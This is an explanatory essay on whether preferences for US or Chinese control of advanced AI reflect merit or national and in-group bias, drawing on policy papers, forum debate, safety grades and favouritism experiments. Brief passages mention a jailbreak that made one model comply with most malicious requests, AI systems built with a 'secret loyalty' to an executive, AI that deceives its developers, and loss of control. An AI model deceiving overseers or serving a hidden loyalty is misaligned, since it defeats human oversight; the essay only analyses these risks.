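# National and In-Group Bias in Judgments About Who Should Control Advanced AI

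## What the claims say, and what would make them biased

Advanced AI means AI capable enough to give whoever controls it large economic, military or political power. Governments, companies and commentators argue about who should control it, and many favour their own country or firm. National and in-group bias is the part of that preference that comes from belonging to the favoured group, not from anything about the candidates. People disagree a lot about how large that part is.

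In July 2025, the White House wrote in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), that "the United States must lead in developing and deploying AI technologies". Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wrote in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a Chinese counterpart by Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (roughly, "Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"), Yu (2026) repeated the Party's call to seize the "commanding heights" of AI in industry and described progress in AI as imperative for "winning strategic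 initiative and realizing the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation".

### Four claims inside "must lead"

A sentence of this kind can express four claims: that an actor is ahead, that it will probably win, that its winning would be better for its own people, and that its winning would be better for everyone. Speakers shift between these claims, often within a sentence or two, but each needs different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

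The claim that an actor is ahead is the easiest to check, and Chinese and American accounts mostly agree that the United States leads. National loyalty is a poor explanation for this belief, since some Chinese sources concede it too. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, "We're leading now over China by a lot and everyone else," according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Anthropic put the American lead in model capability at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. In a March 2026 *Global Times* roundtable on the two countries' approaches, *以开源AI之“水”促世界共享智能红利* (roughly, "Using the 'water' of open-source AI to help the world share the dividends"; Li, Zhang and Wang), Li Zheng, a specialist on the United States, granted that America has the advantage in frontier innovation. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level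 CPC Politburo Study* reports that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China still had shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study by a *Qiushi* research team, placed China in "the first tier of global AI development", which is compatible with second place.

Bias can still enter through the choice of measure. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition (the capability of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition) and ranks capability first, which is where American labs lead. The *Global Times* roundtable emphasises how much AI is used. By March 2026 China was processing more than 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. Each side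 has a respectable reason for favouring its measure, but each also looks good on the measure it favours.

"Will probably win" is a forecast, and being ahead supports it only if leads tend to last. Trump assumed they do in a CNBC interview in July 2026, when he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that the United States was "substantially number one", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). Yu thinks leads are short. He says the interval between top models has shrunk from months to weeks, and leading Chinese firms can often catch up or overtake on a key technology within one or two such intervals. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Otherwise it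 expects something close to parity. The company also dislikes the word "race" because the contest has no finish line, which makes it rather unclear what winning would mean. The US government's own AI page, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI), states that "Under President Trump, our Nation will win", and gives no condition other than his presidency.

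The same page promises a golden age "for the American people", just as Yu writes of meeting the Chinese people's needs for a better life. Both governments could be right about the benefit to their own people, since an American lead could be better for Americans and a Chinese lead better for the Chinese. Someone who backs their own country on this ground is partial, because they give extra weight to their own people's interests, but this is a matter of value and need not involve a mistake about anything.

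Only the claim that an actor's lead would be better for everyone is a claim of impartial merit, and it is the main subject here. Anthropic makes this claim openly. It argues that the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for using it, so if repressive regimes lead, the outcome is likely to be worse "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else". This is a merit argument, meaning one that an actor should lead because of traits anyone could check, such as its institutions or its safety record. Trump has offered a much less developed version. On 13 September 2026 he suggested that winning would itself help to address AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Nine days later, at the UN, he undercut that argument by repeating his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, which implies that there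 are few risks to address.

Chinese writers make the claim too. In the *Global Times* roundtable, the argument is that Americans treat AI as oil, something to own and charge for, while China treats it as water and lets it flow, so that open models allow every country to benefit. *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (Global Times, 2026), a July editorial in the paper's English edition, went further. It cited applause at a Shanghai conference as part of its evidence for the world's high expectations.

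Xi's speech at that conference is harder to classify. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and presented China as a provider of AI as an international public good. Read literally, this is an argument against anyone's sole leadership. At the Politburo session of April 2025, however, he had called on China to "firmly seize the initiative in AI development and governance" (Geopolitechs' translation). A country can want to come first and also want shared rules, and Xi asked for both at that session. He also said there that AI can serve as an international public good, and he called for help to developing countries and a widely accepted framework of global rules. The White House fact sheet also combines national advantage with benefit for others, promising in one sentence both stronger ties with allies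 and continued "technological dominance".

When Americans and Chinese each say that their own country's lead in advanced AI would be best for everyone, at least one side is wrong. Bias is an obvious possible explanation.

### Two senses of bias

"Bias" can mean the gap between a judgment and reality, or the gap between a judgment and an ideal, usually the ideal that all groups should come out equal. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, had to choose between them before they could test language models for slant towards particular countries. Their example is a prediction that people from developing countries have less schooling than people from developed ones. If statistics confirm this, the prediction is unbiased in the first sense but biased in the second, because the reality it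 matches is unequal.

Machine learning research mostly judges bias against an ideal of equality, on the moral premise that individuals deserve equal treatment whatever their group. Choi and colleagues think this standard suits countries badly, because states act from strategic self-interest and how selfishly they act varies by state and issue. Assuming they are all alike would be unrealistic. So Choi and colleagues measure how far a model's portrayal of each country differs from that country's actual record.

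The choice matters just as much for AI. Suppose someone would trust a state with independent courts more than one without them to control advanced AI. That person treats countries unequally, but may not be making an error if independent courts do stop governments from misusing what they control. Whether courts would prevent the misuse of advanced AI is a factual question, and calling the judgment biased does not answer it.

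A narrower form of unequal treatment, and one that is harder to excuse, is judging the same conduct differently according to who did it. If both states use AI to read private messages without a warrant, an observer who calls it security in one and repression in the other needs to justify the difference. The observer might be able to, perhaps because the courts in one state will review the practice later. From here on, "unequal treatment" has this narrower meaning, and "bias as error" means a systematic gap between a judgment and the facts. Neither implies the other, since someone who rates every government as equally trustworthy has no double standard but is surely wrong about some of them, and someone with a flagrant double standard can still arrive at the right ranking by luck.

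In-group favouritism is judging or treating members of one's own group better than others because they belong to it. The reason matters, so a Canadian who thinks well of Canadian institutions on grounds that a Peruvian would accept is not showing in-group favouritism.

Patriotic motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion that flatters or protects one's country. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a Chinese model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. An American reader, for example, is reasoning this way if they accept the result at once but would have asked who ran the test if a Chinese agency had reported the reverse, even if the test is sound.

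Third-party judgments come from people who belong to none of the candidates, such as Brazilians comparing the United States with China. This largely removes national loyalty to either candidate, but outsiders still have something to gain or lose. The White House wants foreign countries to buy American AI, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and offered 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system.

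### Where a skew can come from

Loyalty is a trait of individuals, and it can bias the judgment of someone who has no money in AI, holds no office and will never meet anyone who does.

Money, career or office can bias people's judgments even if they aren't patriotic. Anthropic asks the US government to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI, each of which would hold back its Chinese competitors or help American firms like itself to sell. Yu is both president and deputy Party secretary of his institute, and would be very unlikely to use the Party's own journal to recommend that China settle for second place. When Trump told CNBC that without his policy on power plants for AI companies "we would be in last place", he was judging his own record. These interests make their confidence weaker evidence than the same confidence from someone with nothing at stake,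 but don't show that any of them is wrong. Interested parties are often right, and may know the subject better than anyone else.

A discussion can also produce a skewed verdict even if everyone in it judges fairly, when most of the participants come from one group. Suppose ten facts favour country A and ten favour country B, all equally weighty. Because of what they read and whom they know, people in A have generally heard of the same eight facts favouring A and the same four favouring B, while people in B have generally heard of the same eight favouring B and the same four favouring A. A panel from A pools its knowledge, weighs every fact fairly and finds for A by eight to four. Adding ten more panellists from A changes nothing, since they know the same twelve facts, and neither does asking the panel to be more objective, since its members already are. But if a few people from B join, the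 panel knows at least eight facts on each side and the verdict for A disappears.

An outsider can't easily tell which of these explains a given claim. All three participants in the *Global Times* roundtable held posts at Chinese institutions, and all three concluded that China's approach spreads the benefits of AI more widely. Loyalty could explain their agreement, and so could their jobs or the absence of anyone who would have raised different facts. They could also be correct. The same possibilities apply to a panel in Washington that unanimously reaches the opposite conclusion.

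### Why experience does not correct the judgment

Many biased judgments eventually meet some correction. A fan who overrates the home team, for example, loses bets. Choi and colleagues could check models' answers against real votes for part of their study. They asked each model to vote as a given country on 66 draft resolutions that the UN Security Council had not adopted, then compared the answers with the country's actual votes. Vaguer questions, such as which of two powers is more uncooperative, had no recorded right answer, so they had to build a substitute ranking from voting records.

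No government or company has yet held the power that advanced AI would give, so there is no record of how one would use it. Anthropic makes its case partly through two invented scenarios set in 2028, and it is hard to see what else one could do for a question like this. People usually argue from how an actor has behaved with lesser tools. Anthropic cites the Chinese state's surveillance in Xinjiang, which is real evidence about the people who would be in charge. But the company also argues that repression has always depended on human enforcers and that AI may remove this dependence. If that is right, a government's behavior while it still needed those people is an uncertain guide to what it would do without them. This also applies to elected governments, although they may have more checks left on their power.

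Claims about who is ahead can be checked within months, and forecasts for 2028 can be scored by that year. The claim about what is better for everyone will stay open much longer, because it compares two futures and at most one of them will happen. If the United States leads and things go badly, nobody will be able to observe how things would have gone had China led.

Some people say merit is the reason they want the United States or China to control advanced AI, and several AI companies make a similar case for themselves. Others think that loyalty and interest produce most of these preferences and that the arguments about merit come afterwards. Still others admit to favouring their own country and see no need to correct this.

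## The case on the merits, for the United States and for China

In 2025 Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on the internet forum LessWrong. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He observed that prominent advocates of an American lead seem to take for granted that it would be better, and he asked whether anyone had written a justification. There are several, and some are good. There is also a case for China, and a case for having no preference.

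### Institutions that can correct mistakes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the best-known cases for the United States in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. Any society is probably wrong about something important, so it needs ways to find out and change course. He trusts free societies to keep experimenting and correcting themselves. This argument is better than most because it doesn't require Americans to be wiser or kinder than Chinese people.

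Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could make a permanent dictatorship possible for the first time. Robotic forces programmed to obey one leader would never refuse an order or join a revolt, and AI systems could monitor every citizen for signs of dissent. Anthropic made essentially the same point about human enforcers two years later.

Both then describe how the party has used the power it already has. Aschenbrenner cites the internment of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of a free Hong Kong, and police who call in families when a child overseas attends a protest. Anthropic describes security agencies' use of facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring in Xinjiang, and adds that China has exported such technology to other autocrats. The Washington think tank CNAS argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that the party "collapses the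 boundaries between state, military, and private sector". If so, the party could use a Chinese company's lead in AI for its own purposes.

This evidence can persuade people who have no loyalty to America. A Brazilian or a Kenyan can look at Xinjiang and conclude that the Chinese Communist Party shouldn't have stronger tools. The evidence applies to the party as well as to Xi, since no opposition party can take office and reverse the policy.

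Some of the people who answered Tomás B. added that failures are more likely to become public in the United States. Chinese censorship could hide a warning shot, an early accident that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. One of them cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. The same person admitted that the United States had kept the Manhattan Project secret, but thought the example too old to be informative. Someone else objected that leading labs publish little in any country. That may be true of their research, but accidents also become public through employees, journalists and lawsuits, and the United States leaves much more room for those.

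A harder problem is that AI might weaken American checks on power in the same way it makes Chinese repression worse, by removing the need for cooperative people, whether the leader is a dictator, a president or a chief executive. One reader argued that any group controlling superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, whatever the constitution said. Another replied that keeping such a system from the public would take a team of researchers who were all willing to do something plainly illegal and keep quiet about it. But AI could do those researchers' work too, and an executive could order it to build later systems with a secret loyalty. The United States would still start from a better position, because it has independent courts and voters can remove its leaders, but the courts and voters would have to act while the government still depended on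 people who obey them.

### Safety work and the use of a lead

Anthropic also argues that American labs are more careful about safety. By its account, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the US government test mentioned earlier, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese labs also often release their models with open weights, so anyone can download a model and remove any safeguards it has.

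One of Tomás B.'s readers asked where the Chinese counterparts were to METR, an American group that tests models for dangerous abilities, and whether anyone at a Chinese lab had ever resigned over safety. Another cited a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss the subject, including the risk of human extinction, though much less prominently. In February 2026, Yu Xiaohui's institute added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. Chinese institutions also evidently publish some unflattering results. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and reported that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

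The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies from several countries in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe all failed. The top three companies are all American, which supports Anthropic's claim. But xAI failed just as DeepSeek did, so whether an American lead means a safer leader depends a lot on which American company has it. No company got more than a C- for existential safety, which covers preventing outcomes such as humans losing control of AI altogether.

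Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both think that a large lead would itself make AI safer. A country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems and still be in front. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may be reluctant to regulate. This is plausible, but only if the leader would use its lead for safety. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached red lines, and that some had made their commitments depend on what competitors do. An American lab's closest competitors are mostly other American labs. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, a small number of American labs share the frontier, so much of the competitive pressure would remain after China had fallen two years behind.

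One person replying to Tomás B. points out that hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. A policy such as an export control is more likely to determine whether China gets there three to six months after the United States or six to twelve. Someone could think American control much better than Chinese control and still think those extra months justify only a modest sacrifice.

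### Moral progress

Another argument for the United States concerns the very long run, and it applies even if the Chinese Communist Party were to govern fairly well. With superintelligence, central planners might avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, and most people might live comfortably. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow might also see less reason to police speech, although authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control once secure. But over the past few centuries many societies have come to care about people they once ignored, such as peasants, women and ethnic minorities, and have begun to care about animals. Dissenters drove much of this change. If the party could make its doctrine permanent, its moral mistakes would become permanent too. This could matter more than anything that happens to people alive now, because the future might contain trillions of people.

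This criticism is of China's system of government, not Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage and is a liberal democracy. One reply to Tomás B. cites a 2011 study by Christian Welzel, which used surveys from 87 countries to compare support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free expression and democracy. The apparent gap between Asia and the West disappeared once he controlled for education, access to information and scientific output.

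The argument's weak point is its measure of moral progress. People who find it persuasive often care about animals and distant generations, and they place the West ahead partly because more people there share those concerns. A Confucian or a devout Muslim might measure progress differently. In-group favouritism can easily go unnoticed here, because people's own values feel to them like the standard rather than one of the sets of values being compared. Aschenbrenner's version, in which nobody knows the right values yet, mostly avoids this problem. But it still assumes that an American lead would keep moral debate open, which would be false if a few officials or executives ended up in charge of everything.

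### China's official case

The Chinese government usually tells foreigners that no country should control advanced AI alone, and that poorer countries need both access and a say. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the main statement of this position, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, in July 2025. The 13-point plan makes the United Nations the main channel for global rules and calls on leading AI countries to help others with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. On safety, it proposes timely risk assessments, controls that vary with the level of risk, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety tests.

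A year later China put some of this into practice. Government departments issued a second plan with measures in eight areas, including access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries also signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus and Cuba, but also Brazil, 12 Asian countries and 10 African countries, according to the German broadcaster DW. In his speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Attends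 the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

The case for China is strongest from the viewpoint of a country with no leading lab. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American AI is the backbone of the global economy, and Chinese firms can't compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Kenya's government could reasonably see this as dependence on one supplier. With two suppliers, it could bargain over price and turn to the other if one cut it off. It could prefer this even if it doubted China's benevolence, as long as it believed China wanted its business.

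In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists on the July 2026 meeting, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She also thinks that free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on them. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, suggests Taiwan as a test of China's promise to respect other cultures. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

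The action plan also has a gap. It repeatedly calls for respect for national sovereignty and asks governments to protect privacy, but it sets no limit on how a state may use AI to watch or police its own population. This will reassure many governments much more than it reassures citizens who fear their government.

The two cases disagree about open weights. Both sides accept that nobody can take back a model once a lab has released its weights. Chinese officials see open release as a way to spread the benefits, while Anthropic sees it as giving dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. Which effect matters more depends on how dangerous the model is, and that changes with each generation. The difference between the countries may also be shrinking. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private, although Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that China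 isn't ready to abandon open source.

### A party that fears losing control

Some people who worry about AI escaping human control see an advantage in the Chinese Communist Party's preoccupation with power. Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese elite politics, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that party leaders worry someone will use AI to undermine their authority, so for them "developing the brakes is just as important as developing the AI itself". He cited a speech at Davos in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology, warned against going all out on AI before knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies who can shut down an AI system, and he is almost certain that DeepSeek's headquarters already has such a person.

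The Chinese Communist Party doesn't tolerate independent newspapers, so it is unlikely to tolerate an independent superintelligence. Its motive for restricting AI may be deplorable, but the restrictions could still be useful. Aschenbrenner considered in 2024 that the party might decide AI threatened it and impose stifling regulation, but wrote that he wouldn't count on it. The same caution is probably warranted for people who hope for such regulation.

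China has also put other aims ahead of speed. By mid-2026 it was turning away Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Washington had lifted its ban on selling them and Chinese labs were short of computing power. The government was also publicising court rulings that protect workers whose jobs AI could do, which reduce what a company can save by adopting it. American labs, by contrast, ignored a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. These examples show that Beijing will give up some speed for other goals, but not that it would do so for safety, because refusing the chips helps Chinese chipmakers and protecting jobs helps prevent unrest.

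China's controls on AI may also be aimed at political content rather than loss of control. When Patel asked what would make the party shut AI down, Shih's example was AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could contain it. A system that deceived its developers but avoided forbidden topics might not alarm anyone. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI, but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term.

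Xi may be more worried than that. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina forum that his July 2026 speech contains his first known reference to "loss of control" of AI specifically. She isn't sure he means what safety researchers mean by the term, which is AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle but meaningful shift, but adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models themselves.

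A government has to know that something is wrong with an AI system before it can decide to stop it. An engineer at a Chinese lab would have to report a problem up the hierarchy, where a superior under pressure to deliver might ignore it, as happened in the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl. The engineer could be imprisoned for telling the public. An American engineer can go to a newspaper, but the US government has left companies much of the responsibility for slowing or stopping development, and they have been weakening their promises to do so. China can probably stop a system more directly, but the United States is more likely to find out that it needs to. Which advantage matters more is unclear and may depend on how quickly a failure unfolds.

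### Reasons for having no preference

Several people who answered Tomás B. doubted that nationality matters much. One thought there was more variation within countries than between them, and noted that the upstart company most committed to free software was Chinese. Another concluded that the differences between human political systems would hardly matter compared with the power of a superintelligence. If nobody can control such a system, it matters little which country built it.

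They also disagreed about which country would share the wealth more fairly. One expected it to be China, since American workers' wages had stagnated for decades while productivity grew. Another replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American politics could change quickly if AI upended most people's livelihoods. Both were guessing how a country would behave in circumstances it has never faced.

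People who say Chinese AGI would be worse often don't say for whom, a question raised in a footnote to the reply that cites Welzel's study. An American, a Uyghur and a Nigerian might each give a different, well-informed answer without any of them being mistaken.

### What "China wins" could mean

The most alarming meaning is conquest, in which China uses AI to overthrow or dominate other governments. Aschenbrenner illustrates how this could happen with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Mateusz, in a 2025 analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, is less sure that any realistic lead would be enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan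 and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted.

The evidence about China's intentions, as distinct from its means, is mixed. China has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, whereas the United States has hundreds, and it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Mateusz notes that the party hasn't stated clear views on whether it would seek the kind of AI that could dominate the world. But China claims Taiwan and hasn't renounced force, it fought India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and a country can expand a long way by taking on one neighbour at a time. A weaker power's restraint is also little evidence of how it would act if it were stronger. In 1895 a European might have considered the United States harmlessly inward-looking, and three years later it took the Philippines from Spain.

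Winning could also mean wider influence. Chinese models, data centres and technical standards would spread, and more governments would come to depend on Beijing. Most of Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028 describes this kind of win. Anthropic calls the outcome an "authoritarian triumph", but in its detailed description American models are still a few months ahead. China gains because it adopts AI faster at home, sells cheaper systems abroad and keeps a formidable force of hackers. Democracies would have good reason to dislike this world, but it falls far short of conquest, and a country that buys from both sides might prefer it.

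Or the party could use AI to make its own rule impossible to end. The main losers would be people in China, especially Uyghurs and Tibetans, and the subjects of other autocrats who bought the same tools. This may be the most likely of the three outcomes, and an American lead does the least to prevent it. Surveillance probably doesn't require the world's best model, so China could build a very effective police state even if it were two years behind. To stop it, the United States would have to use its lead to force political change on a nuclear power, a much more aggressive aim than protecting democracies from attack.

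How Americans talk about these outcomes may also affect which one they get. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essay series, argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. If Beijing concludes that Washington wants permanent dominance, it has a strong reason to seek the same.

### Premises that anyone could check

Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could give one state a decisive advantage over all others, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing for it would still be the best policy after other countries had reacted. The arguments about institutions, safety and sharing add further premises to the cases for both the United States and China. People of any nationality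 could look for evidence on each premise below, though some would be much easier to settle than others.

| Premise | Where to look | Does it depend on who governs? |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI of a year or two gives a decisive military advantage | Whether rivals have managed to offset earlier leads, in AI and in other technologies | No |
| A lead lasts long enough to use | How quickly followers have matched each new generation of models | Slightly, through export controls and spending |
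| Racing leaves the leader better off once rivals react | How Beijing and Washington have responded to each other's past moves | Yes, in both countries |
| China would use a lead to coerce other countries | Its conduct towards Taiwan, its neighbours and countries that depend on its trade | Partly: leaders' aims change, but one-party rule removes most domestic restraint |
| The United States would use a lead with restraint | Its recent use of force, and how it treats allies and treaties | Yes, heavily |
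| American courts, Congress and the press could restrain whoever controls the AI | Whether officials obey rulings against them and answer questions from Congress | Yes, though the law itself changes slowly |
| The public would learn of a serious failure sooner in the United States | How long past accidents stayed secret, and what happened to those who revealed them | Partly |
| The leading labs in one country are safer | Independent tests that treat every lab's models alike | Less than on which company leads |
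| A leader would spend its lead on safety | Whether labs that were ahead have ever delayed a release for safety reasons | Partly, through regulation |
| Chinese officials would stop a dangerous system | Cases in which they stopped one for reasons other than censorship | Yes |
| The leader would share the benefits abroad | Prices, terms of access, and whether it cuts countries off during disputes | Yes, in both countries |

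The American case is more vulnerable to the entries in the last column than its supporters tend to admit. They often describe the United States of the past several decades, and several of those who answered Tomás B. said their argument had been stronger under earlier presidents. One said the best case for America was the prospect that someone more ethical would replace Donald Trump within four years. But Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. If Anthropic is right, the next presidential election will come too late to change who is in office when transformative AI arrives, and the case has to rest on the courts, Congress, the press and the labs.

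The case for China is also vulnerable to a change of leader. Shih told Patel that Xi was probably better prepared for advanced AI than American leaders were, because experts in China talk to the top leadership all the time. Patel replied that the American system can, at least in theory, survive a leader who isn't up to the job. A case for China that rests on Xi being well briefed would have to be made again for his successor, and people outside the party will have no say in choosing that successor.

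## The case that these preferences come from loyalty and interest

Sceptics doubt that many people chose which country to favour by checking premises like these. American officials and executives nearly always conclude that America should lead, and Chinese officials rarely conclude that China should follow. Loyalty and self-interest would produce this pattern even if the two countries were equally suited to lead. The sceptics cite experiments on how readily people take sides and the record of who has paid to promote the idea of a race.

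### How little it takes to favour a group

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to test whether people would favour their own group without a conflict of interest or a history of hostility, the obvious explanations for favouritism. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. Each boy then divided points, worth real money, between two other boys, knowing little more than which group each belonged to. The boys favoured their own group, even though, as Lumen Learning's textbook account explains, they never gave points to themselves and so had nothing to gain.

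The boys also wanted their group to come out ahead. One set of options ran from 19 points for a boy's own group and 25 for the other down to 7 for his own and 1 for the other. The first option gave both groups the most, but the boys tended to give up points for their own group to beat the other one. Someone who would accept a poorer world as long as their own country led it in AI would be making a similar choice. But a government has a better reason than the boys did, because a rival that gains more may use the difference against it.

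More than 20 later experiments with variants of this procedure supported the finding, at least under certain conditions. People care much more about their country than about a group based on counting dots, so one might expect national favouritism to be far stronger. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) measured it with 18,411 participants. In each of 12 decisions, a participant had 10 units of money and chose how many to give to a new partner, who had the same choice. The researchers doubled whatever was given. The pair therefore earned the most if both gave everything, but each individual earned more by keeping everything. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or a person of unstated nationality. Most participants played for hypothetical money, but those in Brazil, India and Poland who played for real payments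 showed the same favouritism.

People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was about as large when participants expected their choices to stay private as when they expected the researchers to publish them, so they weren't favoring compatriots just to look loyal. It also didn't vary with the rule of law, religiosity or the other national traits the researchers tested.

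The average effect was small, at 0.22 standard deviations (d). It was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. With a d of 0.22, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to someone else roughly 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. Romano and colleagues built on a meta-analysis of 212 experiments with many kinds of group, in which the average d was 0.32.

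In that meta-analysis, favouritism was weaker when one person divided the money (0.19) than when each person's result also depended on what the other did (0.42). This suggests that people favour their own group partly because they expect something back. Participants in the 42-nation study did expect compatriots to give more, and this belief was accurate, since compatriots gave each other more.

Other results are more mixed. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, the odds that people would make the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other person belonged to their own group. If half of all choices involving outsiders were generous, about 82% of those involving insiders would be, a much larger effect than in the 42 nations. The effect was also stronger among people who were more generous in general, so favouritism isn't limited to selfish people. But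 people evidently don't favour every group they belong to. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, on a mentoring programme with several centres, reports no average preference for people's own centre. 68% of participants treated both centres alike, and the rest split evenly between favouring their own and favouring the other.

A defender of the American or Chinese case can reply that these experiments are all about sharing money. Someone who gives a compatriot extra money hasn't judged any institution, and may know that another country has better courts. In both the meta-analysis and the 42-nation study, people seemed to be helping their own group more than putting down the other one, whereas the claim that China can't be trusted with advanced AI is largely a judgment about the other group.

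This is a good reply, but a small effect can still matter across a whole country. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group if they point in different directions, but loyalty pushes everyone in a country the same way. Suppose a country's people would split evenly on some question about AI if they felt no loyalty. A push of 0.22 standard deviations would turn that into a majority of about 59 to 41. These games don't show whether a push of that size carries over to judgments about governments. Experiments that change only a country's name test this more directly.

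### A third of world history each

*We Made History* (2018) is more relevant to the question. Franklin Zaromb and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what share of world history their country had contributed, from 0 to 100%. The national averages added up to 1,156%, or about 33% per country, even though the sample left out most of the world's countries. They ranged from 11.3% in Switzerland to 60.8% in Russia, according to Singal (2018), *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*. The American average was 29.6%, in the lower half of the countries surveyed.

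Nobody knows the right percentages, but they can't total more than 100%, so the students as a group were badly wrong. Someone who thinks their country made a third of world history may also find it natural for that country to lead in the next important technology. Yu Xiaohui's phrase about the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" seems to appeal to this kind of feeling by presenting AI as a way for China to regain a place it once had.

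Loyalty may not be the main cause, however. Singal reports that the correlation between these estimates and national pride was only 0.2, which means pride accounted for about 4% of the variation. Students mostly learn their own country's history, so examples from it come to mind more easily. This could inflate the estimates of even someone with no patriotic feeling. The students came from a single university in each country, so the figures aren't national averages.

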